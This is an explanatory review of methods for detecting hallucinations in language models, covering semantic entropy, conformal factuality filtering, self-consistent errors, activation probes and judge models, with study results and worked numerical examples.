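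Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for the classifier. The classifier did even worse on question sets it was not trained on. Semantic entropy does not have this problem because it needs no labelled examples.

Farquhar and colleagues use *confabulations* to mean arbitrary errors, where the model might give a different answer next time. Semantic entropy is suited to detecting only these errors, yet it outperformed a classifier that could in principle detect others too. From this, the researchers infer that confabulations were a principal type of error in the models they tested. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because the classifier had only 400 training questions per set and may have been weak.

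Later comparisons gave mixed results. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested small models on trivia and medical questions. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) used compressed models like those that run on phones and included an alternative that takes little compute and measures how many word sequences the sampled answers share. *BEACON* (2026) combined semantic entropy with 30 other features.

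| Study | Model and questions | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | six models, five question sets | 0.790 | 0.698, P(True) |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* | Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | 0.884 | 0.664, token probability |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* | Llama 3.2 3B, medicine | 0.688 | 0.690, token probability |
| *Does the Ranking Hold?* | Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | 0.691 | 0.836, shared word sequences |
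| *Does the Ranking Hold?* | Qwen2.5 3B, trivia | 0.892 | 0.873, shared word sequences |
| *BEACON* | own benchmark | 0.595 | 0.825, combined features |

Llama 3.2 3B answered 64.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly in one study and 6.0% in the other. Compression alone is unlikely to explain such a gap, so the prompts or the marking rules probably differed too. The study with the lower score used 200 questions, so the model got only 12 right. With so few right answers, the 95% interval for semantic entropy runs from 0.499 to 0.859, and the study cannot show which method is better. *BEACON*'s 0.825 comes from the best run of a new detector on its developers' own benchmark, so it probably overstates the detector's performance.

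Measuring word overlap takes little compute and suits short answers, because two answers that name the same person or place usually share words. Other researchers have tried to improve the samples by rewording the question each time. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) combined rewording with a better method of grouping the answers and reached an AUROC of up to 0.887, about 4% above the strongest alternative. Most of the gain came from the grouping method, and only a little from the rewording.

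### Agreement in long scientific answers

Disagreement could be harder to use in long answers, where a model may take different routes to the same result. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, using 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. Responses averaged 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set and 2,403 on the hardest science set.

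One study sampled ten responses to each prompt and measured *answer consistency*, the share of responses that reached the same conclusion, regardless of their reasoning. It compared this measure with stated confidence, P(True) and the product of the individual token confidences. Only answer consistency was well calibrated. Stated confidence and P(True) were close to the maximum for most answers, right or wrong. The product was near zero for every long answer because it multiplied hundreds of token confidences.

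All the questions had either fixed options or a numerical answer, which makes it easy to see whether two responses agree. Müller and colleagues warn that grouping responses would be harder for open-ended questions. They also judged the methods by calibration, and even a well-calibrated score can be high for some wrong answers.

Ten samples also cost about ten times as much computation as one answer. (Researchers have trained classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations, which avoids the extra samples.)

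### Checking an answer claim by claim

A biography may contain ten claims, two of them false. A single score for the whole text can't show which two to distrust, so researchers split the text into claims and score each one.

Farquhar and colleagues did this with GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 claims. Regenerating a sentence does not work, because the new one may be about the person's family instead of their career. They therefore had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. The scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better than semantic entropy only once 20% or more of the claims had been rejected.

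A user still has to decide which scores are too low. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold so that the remaining text is entirely correct at a rate set in advance. They ask GPT-4 for an answer, have it split the answer into claims, and sample five more answers. A claim's score is the number of these five answers that support it, with GPT-4's stated confidence as a tie-breaker. They delete claims that score below the threshold and merge the rest into a new text.

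To set the threshold, people first label the claims in n answers as true or false. For each answer, the method then finds the lowest safe threshold r, which is the lowest at which every remaining claim is true. Suppose an answer contains four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and only the third is false. The lowest safe threshold is then 4, and the filter would also delete the fourth claim, although it is true.

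If α is the permitted rate of faulty texts, the method sorts the n values of r and uses the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 labelled answers and an α of 0.2, this is the 16th smallest. A new answer has its own lowest safe threshold. If the new answer comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 16, so that the chosen threshold is safe for it, is 16/20, or 80%. In general,

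P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but the filter would then have to delete far more of the text. The proof does assume that the labelled and new cases are *exchangeable*, which means roughly that nothing distinguishes the new case from the labelled ones in advance. If the labelled cases are biographies of film stars, the guarantee doesn't extend to biographies of chemists.

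The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions. If a user asks about famous and obscure people equally often, a filter that leaves 80% of texts entirely correct might do so for 95% of the texts about famous people and only 65% of those about obscure people.

### What the filter deletes

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The filter raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims. For questions from Google searches, it raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about 10% of the steps.

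Filtering removes both true and false claims. One of GPT-4's answers described four people called John Estes, including an American football player. The filtered text mentions only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, with his profession and the years of his birth and death.

A filter that deletes everything satisfies the guarantee, because an empty text contains no false claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how often the filtered text was non-empty and still contained enough information to answer the question. They tested the method on models that receive reference texts along with the question. At high target rates, the filter often left empty or uninformative texts. The guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the labelled ones or when the researchers added distracting material.

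Better scores would let the filter keep more. In the same study, small models that check whether the reference text supports a claim did at least as well as language models asked to rate the claim, with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead calibrates how the model samples its answer, so that the answer is more reliable and no filter has to cut it afterwards.

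Scores based on agreement are particularly weak against errors that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose that 30% of the labelled biographies contain a false claim that all five extra samples support. To make 80% of the biographies correct, the threshold has to be above 5, the highest possible agreement score, so the filter deletes every claim. Only the tie-breaker could prevent this, by giving the false claims lower confidence than the true ones.

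### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more answers. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it did.

This definition is strict, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). But Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1. A lower temperature favours the most probable tokens, so samples are more alike and more errors count as self-consistent.

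Tan and colleagues counted both types of error in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

They then tested four models to see how well several scores separate each type of error from right answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models and the two question sets.

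| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Of the three scores, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary between samples but usually the worst at detecting errors that repeat. It fails on repeated errors by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of disagreement. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5, since some right answers vary between samples and so look less reliable than the repeated errors. The results for the other two scores are more informative because the definition of a repeated error does not involve them. Token probability was close to chance in most of the tests, while P(True) kept some ability to detect repeated errors.

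### High-certainty errors on questions a model can answer

A model may repeat an error because it learned something false. If its training text often claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model may say so however a user phrases the question. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looks for a different kind of error, in which a model is highly certain of a wrong answer even though it can give the right one. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is.

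Simhi and colleagues started with questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with its most probable answer and five with sampling. They then put the same questions in new contexts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student named Bob answers questions in a test that he only needs to pass, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. They kept the questions the model now got wrong.

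One study measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a balanced sample. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain by these thresholds.

That range covers only errors on questions the model had answered correctly in plain form, not all hallucinations. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest was about as certain of its errors as a smaller model from the same family. Post-training raised certainty. About 20% of the errors of the base model Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the assistant version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

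Simhi and colleagues checked whether these errors were just noise by measuring how much they overlapped between the two contexts. They divided the number of questions with a high-certainty error in both contexts by the number with one in either context. If each context produced 100 such errors, 40 of them on the same questions, the overlap would be 40/160, or 25%. With certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was between 18% and 36%, depending on the model and dataset. Random selections of the same size from all the errors overlapped by 3% to 13%.

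High certainty therefore tends to recur on the same questions. But if the two contexts produced similar numbers of high-certainty errors, only about 30% to 53% of those in one context recurred in the other. Rewording a question could expose many of the rest, and it should work especially well for these errors because the model gave the right answer when asked plainly. Sampling the same prompt again cannot help if the context leads the model to the same wrong answer each time.

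Rewording the question is less promising when the model has learned a false belief from its training text. A model with such a belief would usually get the plain question wrong too, so Simhi and colleagues' selection leaves these cases out. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer the question in another form, so the self-consistent errors they studied may include both false beliefs and mistakes on questions the model can answer when they are reworded.

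Simhi and colleagues tested three methods that withhold uncertain answers, and all three let through many errors made with high certainty. Raising the required certainty would catch more of these errors but would not solve the problem, because it would also withhold more correct answers. Many correct answers had low certainty even though the model reliably answered the plain question.

### Asking a different model

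Another model may not make the same mistake. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title and year, and all three were wrong. Their disagreement was a warning that a user who asked only one model would have missed.

Tan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B had made self-consistent errors. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. On the others, it gave the right answer, a different wrong one, or answers that varied. Asking a second model can therefore expose most self-consistent errors, although a misconception common in training text may mislead both models.

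When two models disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions the same way every time it is sampled, 50 of those answers are false, and a second model contradicts 45 of the false ones. If the second model also contradicts 10% of the 950 true answers, it raises 95 false alarms, and only about a third of the answers it flags are false. A more accurate second model would raise fewer false alarms.

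*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) applies semantic entropy to answers from several models together, which requires many samples from each. Tan and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer once, and a classifier trained on the second model's activations scores the answer. They tested it on self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on science questions. A classifier that used Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825, and one that used Llama 3.1 70B's had 0.874. Combining the two gave 0.879, so Qwen's activations added very little. Smaller second models helped less. The combined AUROC with Llama 3.2 3B was 0.845.

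## Probes that read errors from a model's internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token, to estimate whether an answer is wrong. The classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained on a second model's activations were probes. On questions like those in their training data, probes often find errors better than semantic entropy does, without needing extra samples. They are less reliable on other kinds of questions. Much of what they detect seems to be whether the model has relevant knowledge rather than whether its answer is true.

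### How a linear probe works

Developers first have a model answer questions with known answers and mark each reply as right or wrong. For each reply, they record the activations at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers. They then fit a logistic classifier:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the reply is wrong. The product w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and b = −0.6, w · h + b is 0.5 and p is 0.62. Developers choose the weights that minimize log loss on the marked replies, then test the probe on replies they held back.

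The model computes the activations h anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation to each answer. But it requires access to the network's internals, which users of commercial models seldom have.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) examined what such a probe uses, testing three models of about 7 billion parameters on paired examples from three datasets. Nearly all of the signal lay in one direction, the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and non-hallucinated examples. Removing this direction reduced detection to chance. A logistic classifier reached an AUROC of 0.952, and twelve more elaborate designs did no better.

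*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found simple linear probes hard to beat when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. About 128 to 256 marked replies were enough for useful performance, and more examples helped only modestly.

### Early claims that models know their errors

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, slightly more complex than a linear probe, on a model's activations. The title claims more than this method can show. A probe may detect answers that are wrong because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, in which case the model has no truth to conceal.

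According to *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026), Orgad and colleagues (2024) distinguished errors caused by missing knowledge from errors in which a model encodes the right answer but writes a wrong one. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) reports that a linear classifier could separate these two kinds of error from each other and from right answers, but only moderately well.

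*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) tested probes on tasks where a model writes from a supplied text. The probes could be accurate on the task they were trained on, but they did not transfer to others. The paper suggests that each probe may have learned quirks of its own dataset, and acknowledges that a consistent hallucination signal may not exist.

### Flagging invented names and dates

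Most of this work used short answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag false entities, such as names, dates and citations, while a model is writing a long answer.

To get training data, the researchers had models answer thousands of factual prompts on subjects including biography, science and law. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer.

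The labels are imperfect, and a human checker agreed with only 84% of them in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia text, the labelling caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it examined. Some of a probe's apparent mistakes are therefore mistakes in the labels, and a probe may also have learned to reproduce some of the labelling errors.

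The probe scores every token, and each entity receives the highest score among its tokens. This helps when only part of a phrase is wrong, as the final digits might be in "born in 2002". Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version, the *LoRA probe*, which adds small trainable adjustments to the model's layers. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
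|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The training data contained no medical answers from HealthBench and no mathematics problems, so the results on those two sets are evidence of transfer.

For long answers, the comparison is probably unfair to semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before an entity and sampled ten continuations, which can differ because they state different facts, even if the model is confident in each one. Farquhar and colleagues had avoided this problem in their biographies by writing a question for each claim. The probes' lead was also smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, where semantic entropy slightly beat the linear probe on MATH (0.852 against 0.845). The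 TriviaQA test was an easy one because it included only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

Even the better probe, the LoRA probe, missed 28% of the hallucinated entities on LongFact at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 100 of 1,000 entities were false, it would flag 72 of the false ones and 90 of the true ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

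### Transfer to other models and to mathematics

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models and tested each probe on text written by the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on text by the probe's own model. The probe's model has to process another model's text before the probe can judge it, which takes extra computation. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did better on text written by smaller models.

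A probe that detects errors in text the model didn't write can't rely only on a signal the model produces when it makes an error itself. It must also use the model's information about the subject. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues found something similar with trained confidence. An early copy of a model judged later copies' answers about as well as the later copies judged their own.

The MATH result suggests that the probes respond to errors in general, since worked solutions contain few names or dates to invent. But solution length alone could explain some of the probes' ability to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, so longer solutions had more chances to contain a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

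The length of the training answers also mattered. On short answers, linear probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short answers. On long answers, probes trained on short answers trailed those trained on long answers by about 0.10.

### Fewer answers and fewer errors

A program can use the probe to score each token as the model writes and replace the answer with "I don't know" once a score exceeds a threshold. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, using a LoRA probe trained with a penalty for changing the model's output. Training without the penalty lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the penalty, the score was 71.2%, and the probe's AUROC on long answers was 0.890, compared with 0.894 without it.

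At a threshold of 0.5, the share of questions Llama 3.3 70B attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and the share of attempts that were right rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 549 to 95 and right answers fell from 212 to 96. The monitor removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones.

Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model's score per 1,000 questions rises from −337 to about 1, a large improvement but only about as good as declining every question. With a weaker model, the result may not be usable. Qwen2.5 7B with the monitor attempted 11.2% of the questions and got only 11.3% of those right.

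### Diffusion language models and noisy questions

If a probe ranks answers better than a model's own confidence does, the activations contain some information about errors that the confidence score lacks. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, measured this gap in *diffusion language models*. These models start with every position in the answer blank and fill them in over several steps, beginning with those where they are most confident. A model's confidence in an answer is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens when it filled them in.

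Yadav and colleagues gave the diffusion model LLaDA 8B 400 school mathematics problems, then the same problems with some characters swapped. Accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. They suggest that the model turns a garbled question into a coherent but different problem, which it solves consistently.

They also tested DREAM 7B, another diffusion model, and two ordinary models that write one token after another. Under noise, LLaDA gave more than 0.95 confidence to 99.2% of its errors, while LLaMA 3 8B did so for 2.2% of its errors. The fourth column below uses a separate cutoff for each model, set to keep about 80% of its answers.

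| Model | Type | Errors above 0.95 | Errors above own cutoff | AUROC, clean | AUROC, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | diffusion | 99.2% | 77.7% | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| DREAM 7B | diffusion | 18.0% | 77.5% | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | ordinary | 2.2% | 74.8% | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ordinary | 8.9% | 75.6% | 0.624 | 0.612 |

Yadav and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 99.2% and 2.2% to where the cutoff falls. LLaDA's scores are nearly all close to 1, so a cutoff of 0.95 excludes almost none of them. Temperature scaling cut the share of LLaDA's errors above 0.95 to 0.4% without changing its AUROC. At the matched cutoffs, all four models' scores were similarly poor at detecting errors. They left 75% to 78% of the errors above the cutoff, compared with about 80% for a score with no information.

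Under noise, both diffusion models ranked their answers worse than both ordinary models. The paper also argues that noise damages the ranking of diffusion models more than that of ordinary ones, but its figures don't show this. AUROC fell by 0.089 for LLaDA and 0.025 for DREAM, the two diffusion models, compared with 0.113 for LLaMA and 0.012 for Qwen.

### Information missing from the confidence score

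Yadav and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to the average activations of the answer tokens, using 200 marked answers. Under noise, the probe raised LLaMA's AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721 and LLaDA's from 0.575 to 0.665. The confidence score did not use marked answers, so part of the gain could have come from the marks. To check this, they fitted ten simpler signals, including answer length and token entropy, to the same marks for LLaDA, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.590. The activations therefore contained useful information that these output scores lacked.

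Token probabilities determine which word comes next, so they need not preserve everything the network computes about the question. The probe did not recover everything either. Sampling one extra answer from LLaDA and checking for agreement gave an AUROC of 0.711, and ten extra answers gave 0.842.

The gain also varied by task. Across eleven benchmarks, the probe helped on five, gave no benefit on five, and lowered AUROC by 0.070 on WinoGrande, a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that scores based on output confidence had a higher AUROC than probes in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, the token entropy of Llama 3.1 8B beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, by 0.938 to 0.918. On short factual questions, the output may therefore already contain most of the information about errors that a probe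 would find.

### Question difficulty and answer type

A high AUROC does not prove that a probe detects falsehood. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) argues that many probes succeed by recognizing the kind of question, and applies this criticism to Azaria and Mitchell's work.

If a model gets 90% of 500 science questions right and 40% of 500 history questions, a probe that recognizes only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.77, although it has no information about any particular answer. Recognizing the question format can also raise a probe's score, because guessing succeeds half the time on yes/no questions and almost never on open ones. So can recognizing questions with faulty answer keys. If a key lists only one of a scientist's several fields, a model will often be marked wrong on questions of that type,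 and the probe will learn to predict those marks from the type of question.

Seo and colleagues propose to estimate how well the question alone predicts errors and subtract this from the probe's score:

model's own contribution ≈ score of the full probe − score from the question alone

If the full probe in the example had an AUROC of 0.90, about 0.13 of it would come from information about the model.

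Other studies show that a probe's performance depends heavily on the question. In a separate comparison by Yadav and colleagues, a probe that used only the question's activations scored 0.647, and adding the answer's activations raised the score to 0.720. *Detection Without Correction* found that a probe's signal, where it existed, was present before the model wrote anything. At that point, a probe can predict that an error is likely but cannot judge the answer. The paper also reports that shifting activations along the probe's direction in seven models corrected none of their errors, whereas a related kind of steering did reduce Whisper's invented text.

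### Familiar subjects

Another explanation is that probes detect whether a model has information about the subject. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) cites evidence that some directions in the activations correspond to known and unknown entities. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the probes' success this explains.

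A model may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", although it has no information about her. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because its training text often mentions him with that city. The second error, like a correct answer, comes from associations the model has learned for the person.

To separate the two kinds, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the text and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the predictions changed by more than the average for right answers. Of 8,787 errors by LLaMA 3 8B, 1,406 met this condition. They then trained and tested detectors separately on each kind of error, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

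| LLaMA 3 8B, AUROC | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they did nearly as well as the probe on unassociated errors. Most of a probe's success on those errors could therefore come from recognizing obscure subjects. On associated errors, page views and token probability did no better than chance, while the probe did somewhat better.

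Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. Their method makes some of the contrast inevitable, because they selected associated errors that resembled right answers in one internal respect. But these errors also resembled right answers in tests not used in the selection, such as the effect of corrupting the activations of the subject's name.

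### Transfer as a test of the explanations

A detector that responds to falsehood, rather than to a question's subject or format, should still work when the subject or format changes. Srey and colleagues tested this on seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes/no questions and multiple choice. They compared 19 sets of features, from raw activations to single numbers.

Probes performed worse when the test dataset differed from the training dataset, especially if the format also changed. Raw activations lost much of their advantage over simpler summaries, such as the spread of the internal states or the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, which kept more of their performance. More flexible classifiers generally did worse than linear ones on new datasets. We would expect this pattern if a probe with thousands of inputs learns regularities specific to its training dataset.

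Srey and colleagues also trained probes on all seven datasets together and applied them to claims in long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. The best of these probes were about as good as semantic entropy with five samples. But a feature that worked in one subject area could perform close to chance in another.

A model's activations may contain a signal of truth even if probes transfer poorly, since a change of format could move that signal to a different direction. But poor transfer shows that users can't assume a probe will find the signal. The model's familiarity with the subject is the best supported explanation for much of what probes detect, because it fits their success on obscure subjects and their weakness on well-known ones. The AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors suggests that probes also detect something about the answer itself.

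### Errors that repeat in every sample

Associated errors probably overlap with the errors a model repeats in every sample, because strong associations tend to concentrate the model's probability on one answer. Tan and colleagues trained probes directly on the repeated errors. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

| Probe's training data | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
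|---|---|---|
| Same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was near or below chance on the same repeated errors, so probes catch many errors that sampling cannot. But Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, which a developer who wants a single monitor would not do. Mixing the two kinds can weaken a probe. When Cheang and colleagues trained a probe on both associated and unassociated errors, AUROC on the unassociated ones fell from about 0.9 to 0.8.

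A probe's performance also depends on what it is trained to predict. *Semantic entropy probes*, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn to predict semantic entropy from the activations. According to Obeso and colleagues, these probes perform somewhat worse than semantic entropy itself. They also learn the wrong target when a model repeats the same error, because semantic entropy is 0 for any answer that never varies.

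Misleading text can make a model err repeatedly on questions it normally answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues inserted plausible false statements into passages, gave the passages to three models, and sampled 15 answers to each question. The models were often wrong in nearly every sample, while their token scores showed little uncertainty. Probes trained on the activations of the most uncertain tokens predicted errors better than the uncertainty scores did.

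## Judge models that check another model's answers

A *judge model* reads another model's answer, along with any source document, and returns a verdict. Unlike a probe, it needs only text. Cheap judges now do about as well as an expensive one on some kinds of hallucination. Adding a second judge helps less than users might expect, because models tend to misjudge the same answers.

### Decision models and five kinds of hallucination

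Most judges are ordinary language models that write out their verdict. A *decision model* instead returns a probability for each option in a fixed list, without writing any text. If asked whether an answer contains a hallucination, it might return 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five decision models: Jev from TypeSafe, d1 from Liquid AI, clef from Cloudflare, pplx from Perplexity and gpt-6-luna from OpenAI. It compared them with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, an ordinary language model that was asked for a verdict and its own estimate of the probabilities. Judging all the items cost $0.21 with pplx and $30.80 with gpt-6-sol.

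The 9,852 items came from six datasets and covered five kinds of hallucination.

| Kind | What is wrong | Datasets | Items | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | a claim conflicts with known facts | FAVABench, HADTest | 1,621 | 344 |
| Factual fabrication | a claim is invented, unverifiable or exaggerated | FAVABench, HADTest | 1,616 | 339 |
| Context inconsistency | a claim conflicts with the supplied source or has no support in it | RAGTruth | 2,675 | 943 |
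| Logical inconsistency | the text contradicts itself | ContraDoc, ROSCOE | 1,646 | 538 |
| Instruction inconsistency | the answer breaks an explicit instruction | IF-RewardBench | 2,294 | 1,600 |

A judge that never flags anything has high accuracy wherever hallucinations are rare. Liu and colleagues therefore used *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to the two groups of answers:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (m + f)/2

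Here m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A judge that never flags anything has an m of 1 and an f of 0, so it scores 50%.

### Accuracy by kind

| Balanced accuracy | pplx | Jev | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 78.9% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | 79.9% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Context inconsistency | 82.7% | 82.5% | 64.0% | 82.7% |
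| Logical inconsistency | 73.3% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 77.1% |
| Instruction inconsistency | 71.1% | 61.8% | 54.2% | 78.9% |

The decision models were weakest on logical and instruction errors. Jev missed 49% of the contradictions in ContraDoc's documents and 81% of those in ROSCOE's chains of reasoning. gpt-6-luna flagged nearly every answer for instruction errors, including 89% of those that had followed every instruction. Subtle errors were harder for all the judges to detect. When an answer broke only one instruction, pplx detected the error 46% of the time and gpt-6-sol 76%. When an answer broke three or more, the rates were 74% and 98%.

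Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found a similar boundary when they compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a larger OpenAI model. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on tasks a judge could decide from the text alone, such as rating chat quality or checking claims against supplied evidence. It trailed by 14 points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the result.

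The scores for factual errors in the table above are probably too high, because they pool two datasets with very different error rates. FAVABench supplies 224 of the 344 answers with a factual contradiction, but only 153 of the 1,277 without one. A judge that flagged every FAVABench answer and no HADTest answer would have a balanced accuracy of 76.6% without checking any claims. pplx scored 65.2% on FAVABench and 76.8% on HADTest, both below its pooled score of 78.9%. gpt-6-sol scored 67.3% and 80.4%, also both below its pooled score.

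All six judges detected factual errors more accurately in HADTest, where GPT-4o had planted one error in each faulty answer, than in FAVABench, where the errors arose naturally. Tests with planted errors may therefore overstate how well judges perform in practice.

### Misses and false alarms at the same accuracy

On context inconsistency, pplx and gpt-6-sol have the same balanced accuracy but tend to make opposite errors. pplx misses 31.5% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 3.2% of the answers without hallucinations, while gpt-6-sol misses 5.9% and wrongly flags 28.8%.

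Suppose a company has each of them check 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain a hallucination.

| | pplx | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers caught | 34 | 47 |
| Hallucinated answers missed | 16 | 3 |
| False alarms | 30 | 274 |
| Share of flagged answers that are hallucinated | 53% | 15% |

With gpt-6-sol, the company catches 13 more hallucinated answers but has to check 243 more good ones, or about 19 for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile for medical advice and too expensive for film recommendations. In the test, 35% of the answers were hallucinated, and at that rate each extra catch would come with fewer than two false alarms. A company that chose its judge from the test results could therefore get more false alarms than it expected.

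The miss rate can also change in use. pplx caught 96% of the answers with three or more unsupported passages but only 57% of those with one. If the answers come from a better model whose hallucinations are fewer and more isolated, pplx may miss a larger share of the answers that contain them.

### The judge's own confidence

Both judges flag an answer when they assign a probability above 50% to a hallucination. A user could lower that threshold to miss fewer hallucinations, with more false alarms, or raise it for the opposite effect. How well this works depends on how good the judge's probabilities are.

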